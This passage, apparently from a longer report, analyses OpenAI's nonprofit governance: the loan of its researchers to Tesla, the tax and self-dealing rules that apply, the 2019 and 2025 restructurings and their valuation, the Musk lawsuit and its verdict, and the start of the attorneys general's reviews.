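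It is less clear whether the board approved. OpenAI's bylaws, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's attorney general, had a rule for deals with any organisation in which a director had a financial interest or held a post. Musk had both at Tesla. Under the rule, his interest alone would not undo such a deal if the disinterested directors knew the material facts and approved it in good faith, or if it was fair to OpenAI. The charter also barred any of the charity's assets from benefiting a director or other private person.

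OpenAI's board could have held a disinterested vote, unlike the foundation's board in *Oberly v. Kirby*, where every director held stock in the company on the other side of the transaction. The registration form names Sam Altman and Chris Clark, the chief operating officer, as directors alongside Musk, and OpenAI's 2017 tax return lists others. But the published accounts of the Tesla work mention no board vote, and Brockman's remark suggests that staff considered the matter settled once Musk had asked.

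### What the work was worth

The cost to OpenAI can be estimated as the number of people × months ÷ 12 × average yearly cost. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which reproduces data from the charity's Form 990s, gives 2017 pay of $748,908 for Sutskever, $424,231 for Karpathy and $264,201 for Brockman. It does not list Gray. A charity must name its five best-paid employees who are not officers or key staff, and Karpathy appears to have been the fifth, so Gray presumably earned no more than Karpathy.

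If Gray earned as much as Karpathy, the four earned an average of about $465,000. Payroll taxes and benefits added 6% to OpenAI's wage bill in 2016, according to that year's return on Siviq, a website of nonprofit data. With the same 6% added for 2017, the average cost per person was about $493,000. If "several months" means three and all four worked full time, OpenAI gave Tesla one person-year of work, worth about $493,000.

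Any of these assumptions could be wrong. "Significant time" may mean half of each week. Karpathy joined Tesla in June 2017, so his reported pay may cover only about six months. Pay was also very different in 2016, when Sutskever received $1.9 million, including a $1 million bonus, and Brockman received $175,000. The lowest-paid of the five employees listed that year earned $172,917, so Karpathy and Gray probably earned no more than that.

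| Assumptions for the four people | Average yearly cost | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two months at half time, 2017 pay | $493,000 | $164,000 |
| Three months full time, 2016 pay without Sutskever's bonus | $377,000 | $377,000 |
| Three months full time, 2017 pay | $493,000 | $493,000 |
| Three months full time, 2016 pay with the bonus | $642,000 | $642,000 |
| Six months full time, 2017 pay, with Karpathy's doubled | $606,000 | $1.2 million |

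These figures measure what OpenAI spent, but tax law values the work at what a willing buyer would have paid. Tesla might well have paid more for a comparable team, because few people had these skills and companies were competing for them. The estimates also leave out the research the four would otherwise have done for OpenAI.

### Was it an excess benefit?

The IRS had classified OpenAI as a public charity in November 2016, so section 4958 applied. Lending staff at a fair price would have been lawful. If Tesla paid nothing, the whole $493,000 was an excess benefit. The initial 25% tax would be about $123,000, and a further tax of $986,000 would apply if the deal was not corrected. OpenAI would also be owed the $493,000 with interest.

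Who would owe the tax is less clear. Musk was automatically a disqualified person because he was a voting director. Tesla was not, since he owned only about a fifth of it and the threshold is 35%. The IRS would have to argue that OpenAI had benefited Musk indirectly by helping Tesla, and could point out that he ran the company and had asked for the help himself. Musk could reply that about four-fifths of any gain went to Tesla's other shareholders. If only his share counted, the excess would be around $99,000 and the first tax about $25,000.

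Musk could also point to his donations, which he put at $38 million in his testimony. That is about 77 times the central estimate. But a gift is not payment for services, so if part of the money paid for borrowing engineers, that part was not a donation. He also could not easily treat the engineers' work as compensation for his unpaid board service, because under the tax code a benefit counts as pay only if the charity clearly intended it as pay when providing it.

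The donations matter more under state law, where the question is whether the deal was fair to OpenAI. A disinterested board might reasonably have lent four people for three months to keep a donor who gave $5 million a quarter. But to defend that choice, it would need to show that it had considered the cost and alternatives such as billing Tesla.

Even if the IRS had found an excess benefit, OpenAI would probably have kept its tax exemption. The central estimate is less than 2% of the $28.7 million the charity spent in 2017, and there is no sign the arrangement was repeated.

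### Karpathy, Neuralink and Sutskever

OpenAI says the Autopilot work led Musk to recruit Karpathy. Brockman testified that Musk came to him afterwards with "an apology and a confession" and said he had offered Karpathy the job of running Autopilot, and that Karpathy had accepted. Musk says Karpathy had already decided to leave. Brockman said neither man had told him that.

Hiring Karpathy took no charitable property. The months before the offer are different, because OpenAI was paying him while Tesla could see how well he did the job. The hire also raises a question of loyalty, because OpenAI lost one of its best-paid researchers to a company run by Musk, its director. If Karpathy was leaving anyway, Musk's offer harmed OpenAI much less, but Musk could still have told Brockman before making it.

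Musk also let Neuralink, his brain-implant company, approach OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, suggested while cross-examining Musk that he had tried to hire away top researchers in 2017 despite his duties as a director. Savitt showed jurors an email in which Musk told a Neuralink executive that he had "no problem" with the company pitching jobs to OpenAI's researchers.

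Musk replied, "I believe it's a free world," and added that people should have the right to work where they want. The researchers could leave whenever they liked, but Musk's duty of loyalty limited what he could do while on the board, so his reply is a good defence of them but does not answer Savitt's point. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that, under questioning from his own lawyer, Musk said that as far as he knew Neuralink had not poached anyone. He also said he did not think he had seriously recruited anyone but Karpathy for Tesla.

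Musk's messages from February 2018, when he left OpenAI's board, show that he at least planned to move people from OpenAI to Tesla. Shivon Zilis, an informal adviser to OpenAI who also worked for Tesla and Neuralink, asked him whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". Musk said yes, but added that his side would "actively try to remove three or four people" and bring them to Tesla. On the day he resigned, Zilis suggested that he might be able to get Sutskever to move. Sutskever stayed, and OpenAI's tax returns list him for years afterwards.

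Musk was open about his general intention. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about a 2018 staff meeting that nearly all of the 50 or 60 employees attended. Musk told them he was leaving the board because Tesla planned to speed up its AI work, and that he expected to recruit engineers, Local News Matters reported.

A former director has much more freedom to recruit than a serving one but still may not exploit confidential information. The offer to keep information flowing may therefore matter more than the hiring plan. Zilis joined OpenAI's board in 2020. According to Luciano-Adams, when Zilis was asked at the trial whether passing information to Musk had been part of her job as a director, she answered "Certainly not".

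Zilis testified that Tesla concentrated on practical uses of AI such as Autopilot, while OpenAI did fundamental research aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Her testimony makes Karpathy's move look less like a loss to a competitor. But Musk had raised the idea of an AGI lab inside Tesla as early as 2017. Zilis said the idea "never got legs".

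### The "unclean hands" defence

OpenAI raised the defence of unclean hands against Musk, under which a court may refuse to help a claimant who has acted wrongly in the matter he is suing over. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the defence rested on his efforts to hire away OpenAI's employees for a rival AI business. Courthouse News' *Rhetoric, accusations pepper close of Musk-Altman courtroom slugfest* describes it more broadly, as a claim that Musk was a bad actor whose lawsuit was causing OpenAI undue harm.

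No court has ruled on whether the Tesla work or the recruiting was improper, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form had eight questions and began with the time limit, which could end the jury's work at once, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). The nine jurors reached their unanimous finding in less than two hours.

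A ruling for OpenAI on its unclean hands defence would not have repaid the charity for its researchers' time. The defence can defeat a claimant's case, but it does not entitle the other side to damages. To recover the cost, OpenAI would have needed its own claim against Musk or Tesla.

### Why no control acted for nine years

OpenAI's tax return for 2016 reports the usual safeguards: a conflict-of-interest policy, yearly disclosures by insiders and regular monitoring. The treasurer and the chief operating officer reminded directors and officers of the policy every year. But such a policy only works if someone treats a request as a transaction. Musk asked for help rather than proposing a contract, and two of the senior people who might have objected, Brockman and Sutskever, went to Tesla themselves.

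The public filings were unlikely to reveal the arrangement. The salaries appeared on OpenAI's return as ordinary research pay, and Musk's stake in Tesla was too small for the company to count as a 35% controlled entity on Schedule L. ProPublica marks the 2017 return as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions. This is weak evidence that OpenAI disclosed the Tesla work, because the 2016 return has the same mark and its Schedule L entry is a $3.75 million loan from Altman to OpenAI.

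California's attorney general had even less information. A charity must register with the office within 30 days of first receiving assets. OpenAI received its first assets on 7 January 2016, but the office did not receive its registration until 28 August 2017, after Karpathy had left for Tesla. Registering earlier would probably have changed little, because the form has no question about where employees spend their time.

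OpenAI knew enough to sue, but it had reasons to avoid a conflict with Musk. He kept paying the rent on its offices through 2020, by which time California's three-year limit for such a suit had passed. OpenAI says the split seemed amicable until Musk prepared to launch his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI published its account of the Tesla work only when Musk was suing it, and used the episode to discredit him rather than to recover the money.

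The federal deadline for taxing an excess benefit has very probably passed too. The IRS generally has three years from the filing of a charity's return to assess the tax, or six if the return did not disclose the deal. OpenAI's return for 2017 was due by November 2018 at the latest, so even the longer period would normally have ended in 2024.

California's attorney general may have a little longer, because the office's ten-year limit runs out in the first half of 2027 unless somebody gave it written notice of the arrangement. The office would have to show that the state's self-dealing law covers a Delaware charity based in California, that lending staff counts as a transaction, and that Musk's interest in it was material. Musk could argue that his interest, a fifth of a few hundred thousand dollars, was not material to a billionaire.

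## OpenAI's move of staff and research into a for-profit company

The work at Tesla probably cost OpenAI about half a million dollars. In 2019 the nonprofit went much further and moved all its employees and nearly all its research into a company that could pay profits to investors and staff. OpenAI announced the change, kept control of the company and took a stake in it. The main dispute is therefore whether the charity received enough in 2019, and again in October 2025, when it exchanged its profit rights for ordinary shares.

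### The nonprofit years, 2015 to 2018

Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 and agreed that the nonprofit would own the technology it developed. Much of the undisputed history comes from Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, which FindLaw reproduces as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk gave $38 million, of which $12.7 million paid for office space. Microsoft sold OpenAI discounted computing power in 2016 in return for being named as a sponsor.

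By 2017 the founders thought AGI would cost more to build than donors would ever give. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", while the other three leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. In September Musk told them he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

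Brockman's private notes from that November are less definite. He wrote that he did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the notes selectively, and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his control.

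### The 2019 transfer

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary called OpenAI LP. A company representative testified that the nonprofit then transferred every employee to the subsidiary, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed.

OpenAI LP capped the profits its investors and employees could earn. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Anything left after everyone had reached their caps, known as the residual, would go to the nonprofit. The same representative put the total cap "north of $250 billion", so the residual would be worth nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history.

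OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general, says that the nonprofit exchanged its assets for a capped stake as well as the more remote residual. According to the letter, the board had commissioned an independent valuation, and the stake matched it. Such a valuation is also the second step towards the federal presumption of fairness. But the lawyers did not give the figure, so outsiders cannot check it.

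The nonprofit's board approved the transfer, and several directors had an interest in it. Two of them, Brockman and Sutskever, would work for the new company and could share in its profits. Reid Hoffman, another director, invested through his charitable foundation and led the first funding round with the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. OpenAI said at the time that only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and that those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

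No regulator approved the deal in advance. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had reported the change to California's attorney general, citing a registration renewal dated 30 November 2020, 20 months after the announcement. California requires charitable corporations incorporated there to give the attorney general 20 days' notice before they dispose of substantially all their assets. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation and could argue that this rule did not apply to it.

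### Microsoft's agreements

Microsoft knew early on that donors might object to OpenAI's commercial plans. When Altman described the plans in March 2018, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of them. He wrote that he could not imagine they had paid to gather talent in an open project so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". According to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* (2026), Scott later told the jury that he had backed an investment anyway to keep Microsoft competitive.

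| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most it could take out | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 |

The nonprofit and its subsidiary both signed the 2019 collaboration agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft became the only supplier of cloud computing to both and received an exclusive licence to sell one of their models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model openly. Amendments in 2021 and 2023 widened Microsoft's rights to the technology. In return, Microsoft built supercomputers for training OpenAI's models and paid billions of dollars into the for-profit side, but nothing directly to the nonprofit. OpenAI says the two sides negotiated every arrangement at arm's length.

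The annual increase weakened the cap. If it compounds, the limit on the 2023 investment would double about every four years, and the residual would start at an ever higher level of returns. In February 2022, Altman had also shared a plan to restructure OpenAI with Microsoft. According to FindLaw, the plan aimed in part to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk", apparently the risk that tax authorities would object to a charity running a business that enriched private people.

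### What Brockman received

In 2017, Brockman wrote in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the time of the 2026 trial, his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion. OPB reported that investors valued the company at $852 billion, so his stake was about 3.5% of it.

He received the stake for his work. As a director and officer of the nonprofit in 2019, he was subject to the rules on excess benefits, but the test for pay is generally based on its value when the parties agreed to it. Rights to the capped profits of an unprofitable research company may have been worth little in 2019, and a later rise in value does not turn fair pay into an excess benefit. Any grants he received in later years, when investors already valued OpenAI in the billions, would need to pass the same test based on their value in those years.

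OpenAI says it needs to give its employees stakes to recruit and keep people who could earn fortunes at Google or Meta. That is a good argument for paying market rates, but it does not settle who should have set the pay of a founder who chaired the charity's board, or whether the nonprofit's other directors had independent advice when they set it.

### The pledge of computing power

OpenAI's for-profit side also controlled the computer chips. In July 2023 the company formed the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

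The promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, equal to a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company had 100 units then and 500 two years later, the team's 20 units would have fallen to 4% of the total. OpenAI also said it would spend the 20% "over the next four years" but published no schedule, so it could claim to be on track while providing very little in the first year.

In May 2024 the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. His sources were anonymous, but Leike had publicly written when he resigned that month that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Sutskever left the same week as Leike. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year programme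 and moved the remaining members to other research groups.

The computing power already belonged to the company, so no charitable asset left the nonprofit in this episode. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and could have ordered it to keep its promise of computing power to Leike's team. Nobody else could enforce the promise, because the team had no contract and no donor had made keeping the promise a condition of a gift.

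### From the 2024 plan to the recapitalization

The board had tried to use its power over the company in November 2023 by dismissing Altman as chief executive. Virtually all of OpenAI's employees backed him, and he returned within days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, Law360 reported. Critics of OpenAI have said the employees were protecting their stakes, but OpenAI calls this an "outrageous claim" with no support. Whatever the employees' motives, legal control gave the nonprofit much less power if everyone who built the technology could leave together.

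In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and fund charitable work in areas such as health and education. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to intervene. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

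The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its capped stake and its right to the residual. In return it received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers, but The Information reported that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached $5 trillion.

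Fortune reported that Microsoft received a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft. Employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

The Foundation's board approved the exchange, as did Microsoft, which could have blocked it. The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose it, subject to conditions. No one held open bidding for the Foundation's interest.

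### Was 26% a fair price?

The exchange removed the caps on returns for everyone. Under the terms in the January 2026 ruling, Microsoft's first three investments could have returned at most $104 billion at the time of the exchange ($20 billion, $12 billion and $72 billion, after one increase of 20%). Its new shares were worth $135 billion and have no upper limit. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Microsoft would have collected the $104 billion only from future profits and could not sell $135 billion of shares at once. Even so, it is hard to argue that the exchange cost Microsoft anything.

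Whether the residual or the 26% share is worth more to the Foundation depends on how large OpenAI becomes. The residual paid nothing until the other holders had received their capped profits, then paid everything beyond that. The 26% share pays something at any size. The table compares the two for different totals of profit paid to all holders over the company's life. It leaves out the nonprofit's old capped stake, the warrant and any dilution from new investors. It uses the $250 billion cap from the 2019 structure and also a $1 trillion cap, because later investments added to the total.

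| Total profits paid out | Old residual, if caps total $250 billion | Old residual, if caps total $1 trillion | New 26% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The break-even point is the total cap divided by 0.74, or about $340 billion with the lower cap and $1.35 trillion with the higher one. The Foundation is better off with shares if OpenAI is worth less than that, and worse off if it is worth more. Its losses are greatest if OpenAI succeeds at what it was founded to do. Obsolete cites a scenario, built on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of AGI, in which OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion. Under the old structure, Microsoft would have received under 1%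 of that and the nonprofit nearly all of it. A 26% share would be worth about $8 trillion.

OpenAI answers that the company could not have grown so large under the old structure. Its lawyers wrote that many investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the company could not offer ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change in structure. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, argues that the Foundation's stake grows in value with the business and pays for more charity. Altman has said that profit caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there are many competitors.

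The table offers a way to test this argument. Suppose the old OpenAI would have paid out $1 trillion, with caps totaling $250 billion. To give the Foundation the $750 billion left after the caps, the new company would have to pay out almost $2.9 trillion, nearly three times the old company's total. If the caps totaled $1 trillion, nothing would have been left, so any profit at the new company would put the Foundation ahead. Whether the argument holds therefore depends largely on the total of the caps in October 2025, which OpenAI has not published.

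Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubts that the caps held OpenAI back, because a limit of 100 times the investment would hardly discourage anyone. Obsolete argues that investors had little reason to fight for the removal of the caps unless they thought OpenAI might reach them. But the later caps were much lower, and an investor limited to six times his money might well have preferred shares in another AI company.

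### The price of control

Buyers usually pay more per share for a controlling stake than for a minority one, a difference known as the control premium. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to between 20% and 40% of the new company, before counting its right to profits. At the $500 billion valuation implied by the Foundation's stake, that share would be worth $100 billion to $200 billion.

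OpenAI replies that the Foundation sold no control, so no premium was due. The Foundation can still appoint the company's directors and remove them at any time. But directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance its public purpose against the interests of shareholders and others affected by its conduct. The old company put the mission ahead of profit, and the attorneys general restored the mission's priority only for safety and security. The Foundation therefore lost some of its power over what directors must consider. That power was worth something, although probably less than Mowshowitz's estimate for control as a whole.

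The only outside bid came from Musk and a group of investors, who offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI in February 2025. Investors had last valued the company at $157 billion, so a 26% share would then have been worth about $41 billion, less than half the bid. At the following month's $300 billion valuation, it would have been worth $78 billion, still less than the bid. The Foundation's eventual $130 billion stake exceeds the bid because OpenAI's value rose so much during 2025.

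The board rejected Musk's offer, and OpenAI's lawyers called it a sham by a competitor trying to disrupt its fundraising. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI abandoned its for-profit plan, which supports OpenAI's view. Fair market value assumes a buyer who only wants the asset, but Musk owned xAI, a rival that would gain from OpenAI's difficulties. The board could also reasonably refuse to sell him control of a safety mission at any price. Still, the bid is some evidence that control was worth tens of billions of dollars, and a board negotiating for the charity could have used it to ask for more.

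### Blue Cross of California

The petitioners who wrote to California's attorney general compared OpenAI to nonprofit health insurers that became businesses in the 1990s. The best-known, Blue Cross of California, moved most of its operations into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, in 1993. It sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public and kept the rest. Because Blue Cross itself was still a nonprofit, it argued that it had not converted and owed nothing to charity.

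Consumer advocates and state legislators objected. The Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans in California, eventually insisted that the public receive the full value of the business. When Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996, two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received cash and stock worth about $3 billion.

OpenAI dismissed the comparison, saying that its nonprofit was not converting and that the cases the petitioners cited relied on a statute about health facilities. Blue Cross had also said it was not converting when it moved its business into a subsidiary. OpenAI's second point is stronger, because a health insurer needs a state licence and its regulator can withhold approval. An AI company needs no comparable licence, so the attorneys general would have had to go to court.

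The shares are not directly comparable either. Private investors had supplied OpenAI with tens of billions of dollars and expected a return, while Blue Cross had built its business largely without them. But the Blue Cross case shows that a nonprofit's first valuation of its own obligations can be far too low, and that a regulator who keeps negotiating may raise it by billions. OpenAI seems to have known about the precedent, since two of the people it chose in 2025 to lead a commission on its charitable work, Robert Ross and Daniel Zingale, had been executives at the California Endowment.

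### Caracci v. Commissioner

The government can also use tax law to challenge a low price, but it must be able to prove what the asset was worth. The Caracci family ran Sta-Home, a group of tax-exempt home-nursing agencies in Mississippi. In 1995 they transferred all of its assets to companies they owned, which took on its debts in return. The family's appraiser concluded that the charity had lost nothing because its debts exceeded the value of its assets.

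The IRS disagreed and demanded more than $250 million in taxes under section 4958. In 2002 the US Tax Court valued the assets at about $18.7 million and the debts at $13.5 million, leaving an excess benefit of about $5.2 million, a small fraction of what the IRS had originally claimed.

In 2006 a federal appeals court reversed the Tax Court and ruled for the family. The judges held that the Tax Court was wrong to value Sta-Home by comparing it with profitable, publicly traded companies. Sta-Home had lost money in most years, and nearly all its patients were on Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, which at the time paid such agencies little more than their costs.

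The decision would help OpenAI defend the 2019 transfer. OpenAI also had no profits, few comparable sales existed, and its board had obtained an independent valuation. The IRS would have to show what unreleased AI research was worth in March 2019, without relying on the value ChatGPT later gave it. The normal three-year period for assessing tax on the transfer has also passed.

The 2025 exchange is easier to value because investors were buying OpenAI's shares at known prices. The period for assessing tax on it is also still open. Brockman left the nonprofit's board in November 2023, so he remained a disqualified person under the five-year rule. If he and other insiders gained from the removal of the caps at the Foundation's expense, the IRS could argue that they received an excess benefit. The IRS has announced no such claim, and the Foundation's old residual would be very hard to price.

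### How Musk got into court

As a donor, Musk tried to challenge the whole sequence. He first sued in a California state court in early 2024, withdrew the case that June, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. The federal case contained 26 claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and, later, Microsoft.

Most of the usual legal routes were closed to Musk. He was no longer a director, and in April 2025 California's attorney general refused to let him and Zilis sue as relators, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). In May Gonzalez Rogers dismissed three derivative claims, in which Musk sought to recover money on the nonprofit's behalf.

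Musk argued that his own gifts to OpenAI had created a charitable trust, which requires a donor who intends to create one, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. He said he had given on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. OpenAI answered that he had given the money for its general purposes, and that such a gift does not create a trust.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she said that if Musk's donations had created a trust, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026 she ruled that Musk had standing and left whether a trust existed for trial.

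Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning on standing matters to other donors. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, an older summary of American trust law, says that creating a charitable trust does not by itself entitle a person to sue to enforce it. She held that California courts follow the third edition, from 2012, which says that it does. She also relied on a 2005 case in which a court allowed a donor to sue the University of California, Los Angeles, for failing to meet the conditions on a chair the donor had endowed in heart and chest surgery.

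OpenAI also objected that Musk had given through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity and through an affiliate of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and that those intermediaries owned the money once he had handed it over. Gonzalez Rogers held that this did not matter, because Musk had advised them to give to OpenAI and they had done so. She warned that the opposite rule would leave many charitable trusts without enforcement. She also applied California law to OpenAI despite its Delaware charter, because its main office, activities and charitable assets were in California.

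These rulings significantly strengthen donors' position, but they come from one trial judge and do not bind other courts. They also help only donors who can show that they attached conditions to their gifts.

### What Musk asked for

Musk's limited standing became a problem when he had to name a remedy. In January 2026 he asked the court to make the nonprofit pay him personally more than $100 billion. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had multiplied the company's value by the nonprofit's share, then by the portion he attributed to Musk's contributions. The final figure at trial, which included Microsoft's gains, was $134 billion, about 3,500 times what Musk had donated.

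Musk's lawsuit alleged that a charity had been looted, yet it would have transferred much of the charity's wealth to Musk, a donor. On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, he instead asked for all gains to be returned to the nonprofit, Altman to be removed from its board, Altman and Brockman to be removed as officers, and the recapitalization to be undone.

OpenAI (2026) told the court that this was an ambush. It argued that if the money went to the nonprofit, the claim was derivative, and the judge had already ruled that Musk could not bring a derivative claim. California law lets only directors, a minimum number of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal. Musk's own expert on nonprofits had testified that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, not the 2025 deal.

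OpenAI had an interest in making the change look improper, but donors do face the difficulty it raised. A donor who asks for money for himself appears to be raiding the charity, but he may lose his right to sue if he asks for it on the charity's behalf. A narrower request, such as an order enforcing the conditions of the gift, avoids this problem but would have done little to reverse transactions worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

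### The verdict

Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The trial began two days later on claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at Musk's expense). Microsoft faced a claim that it had helped with the breach. The jury was advisory, so the final decision was up to Gonzalez Rogers.

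Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had demanded control, left when he did not get it and sued only after starting a competitor. On 18 May the jurors found that he had sued too late, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Wazzan had been testifying about remedies for an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce a verdict.

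Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so he had to show that his claim arose, or that he could first have discovered it, after early August 2021. He said the breach became complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI could point to earlier warnings. Altman had sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

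Musk did not know all the details of the restructuring in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers had found no evidence that Altman told him how large the profit cap was or that the nonprofit had transferred substantially all its assets. The jurors did not explain which event started the limitations period, but their verdict suggests that a donor who hears of a restructuring should ask for the terms at once rather than wait until it is clear how much the charity has lost.

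Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" because the evidence was substantial. Savitt, for OpenAI, called the decision substantive and said Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Molo called the decision technical and said the evidence of a breach was strong.

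### Judgment, appeal and open questions

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to avoid a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. But Law360's list of developments to 22 May 2026 includes neither a written judgment nor a notice of appeal.

The delay may be procedural. Gonzalez Rogers had split the case in two, and the second part, including antitrust claims by Musk's side and counterclaims by OpenAI, was still pending. A party can normally appeal only once the court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on some of them.

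The advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law in *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). Under the federal rules, the judge must make her own findings of fact. The appeals court would overturn those findings only for clear error, which is hard to show on a question such as when Musk should have known.

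If Musk won an appeal on the time limit, he would still have to prove that his gifts created a trust and that OpenAI broke the trust's terms. OpenAI could also ask the appeals court to reject the ruling on donor standing. No court has decided whether the nonprofit received fair value in 2019 or 2025, or whether Altman and Brockman unfairly enriched themselves.

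## The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI and their first year

No court has ruled on the recapitalization, so the main outside check on the OpenAI Foundation's dealings with the company it controls is a set of promises OpenAI made to two state attorneys general in October 2025. Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that hold assets in his state. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which her office said are "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case.

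### How the two reviews began

The consumer group Public Citizen asked California Attorney General Bonta in early 2024 to review OpenAI's nonprofit status. It wrote to him again after Musk sued, according to its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. The investigation therefore began around April 2024, before OpenAI had announced any plan to restructure.

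Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI meant to turn its nonprofit into a public benefit corporation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired outside lawyers and an independent financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis. She disclosed the investigation in a court brief she filed as a non-party, Mealey's reported in *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*.

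In April 2025 more than 50 organisations petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion until he had calculated the full market value of the charity's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that amount to independent nonprofits. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, chief executive Fred Blackwell valued those assets at more than $300 billion. At the time, investors valued the whole company at about that much, so his estimate left almost nothing for them.

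The same month, legal scholars, AI experts, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees sent both attorneys general an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025). They were less concerned with price than with who would control AGI. They argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only a possible means to that end.

### How much the attorneys general changed

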